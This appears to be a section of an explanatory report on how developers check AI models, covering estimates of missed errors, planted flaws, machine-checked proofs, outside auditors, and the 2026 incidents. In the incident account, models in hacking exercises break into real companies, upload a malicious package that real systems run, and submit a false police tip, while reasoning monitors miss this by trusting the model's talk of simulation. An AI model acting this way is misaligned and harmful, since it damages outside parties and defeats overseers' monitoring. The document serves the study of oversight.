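As the reviewers' blind spots overlap more, they miss more errors, but the estimate of missed errors falls. A company that used this method to compare pairs of reviewers would choose the worst pair.

Errors that neither reviewer can see don't affect the estimate. If the ten hard errors were of this kind, each reviewer would find 81 of the other 90. The estimated total would be 90, which implies about one error left, when about eleven would actually remain. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't correct the estimate.

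When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the method's estimate is too low, so a high estimate is still a good reason for alarm. A low estimate is reassuring only if developers have a separate reason to think the reviewers would miss different errors.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors can give developers such a reason. They also help developers estimate how many real errors there were. For example, if a person finds 80% of the planted errors and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones. Planting also makes errors more common, which may help keep reviewers alert.

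Small tests leave a lot of doubt. A reviewer who misses 3% of errors still has about a 5% chance of finding all of a hundred planted ones. A larger problem is that the planted errors may not resemble the real ones. In the example with 90 easy and 10 hard errors, suppose the developers plant only easy ones. The person finds 90% of the planted errors and 82 of the real ones, so the developers estimate that there were 91 real errors and that nine are left, when in fact 18 are left.

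Wen and colleagues tested whether a detector that works on planted flaws also works on natural ones. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a particular trigger appeared, then used a probe to detect the flaws. Given one sound program and one flawed one, the probe could tell which was which 99.3% of the time. When Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of the probe on incorrect programs written by a model they had trained, it did little better than guessing. A developer who had tested the detector only on planted flaws would have thought it nearly perfect.

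Bowkis and colleagues suggest making the planted errors harder to find. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. This should be a more demanding test, though the agent can hide only errors it can generate. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing reviewers on completed research projects, where people already know the right answers and nobody has to invent the mistakes.

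Errors that actually got past a check may be the best test material. Anthropic has rebuilt parts of its 2026 security incidents as tests, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without going outside the permitted systems. In one such simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real situations. However, tests built from escaped errors can include only the errors that somebody eventually noticed.

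### Proofs that a machine can check

For some questions, developers can avoid both human and AI judgement. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, however convincing the writing is. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors that current models make, and a working proof checker would reject all of them.

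People still have to decide whether the statement proved is the one they wanted. Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort lists and proves that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returned an empty list would also satisfy this statement. The developers also need a proof that the output contains the same items as the input. If they trained systems to produce proofs, the remaining errors would tend to lie in whatever the formal statement left out.

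Nobody can yet write down "this model is not scheming" in a form a proof checker could use, so proofs can't replace most of the evidence about alignment. Proofs are more promising for the software around a model, such as the program that is supposed to cut a test off from the internet.

Anthropic's incidents show where even a proof would stop helping. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that had built the tests left the models with an open internet connection, and they got online without having to defeat any barrier. A perfect proof that the isolation software worked would not have covered machines that somebody had set up wrongly.

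### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Incidents during real-world use are valuable evidence because they don't depend on what an evaluator thought to test. But they are useful only if somebody notices them, and in Anthropic's case noticing them took a long time.

The most serious incidents happened in hacking exercises. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access and asked them to break into a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 instead broke into a real company with the same name as the target. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. A third model broke into an unrelated company's application. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

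In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 visited random web pages and made up tasks to do there. It submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder.

| Incident | When it happened | How Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 hacking exercise | January | While assembling transcripts for an outside investigator, in August | About seven months |
| Three other hacking incidents | From April | In a review of test records, on 24 July | Three months or more for the earliest |
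| False police tip | 18 July | In its own test logs, on 28 September | 72 days |

OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to begin the July review two days later. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe, and Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs about whether the setting was real.

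Two of the three affected organisations in the July report had not detected the activity either when Anthropic reached them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. PyPI's security systems, however, removed the malicious package after about an hour. The police tip had gone to spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found the tip.

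The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, seems to have done better. On 4 August, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests.

Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed the records that contained the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review those that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. That tests the method on only four cases, and a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. The result also can't reveal any incidents that Claude doesn't recognise as incidents.

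Human and AI evaluators also misinterpreted what they found in the same way. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model mostly carried on as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

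Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read models' reasoning and found that they too would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they judged from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. One case can't show how often people and AI monitors fail together, but here both relied on the same misleading account. The researchers corrected their view by running experiments, which a second reader could not have done from the transcript alone.

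### What outside auditors will be able to examine

Outside auditors are about to become a regular part of checking AI models. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

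The commitments that The Jerusalem Post quotes are much clearer about dates than about access. They call for controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, but they don't specify which transcripts, models or employees an auditor may see. Under the accord, companies set up their own safety controls and then submit them to internal and external review, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). An auditor could therefore end up checking whether a company follows its own rules, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

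Earlier outside reviews suggest what auditors could ask for. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and other materials. In another review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The risk may still be low, but outside reviewers found a weakness in an argument that the company was prepared to publish.

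People who only read a company's report can check its reasoning, but they are unlikely to find evidence that nobody collected. METR's investigation of the hacking incidents goes beyond reading a report. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. The arrangement proved useful before the investigation started, because while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the records its own search had missed.

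Raw records can mislead auditors too. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, and 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Auditors would be harder to mislead if they could compare transcripts with network logs, choose their own samples and run their own tests on the models.

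They would also need to know what happens after a model fails. If a company keeps retraining the model until the auditor approves it, the auditor's verdict becomes a training target.
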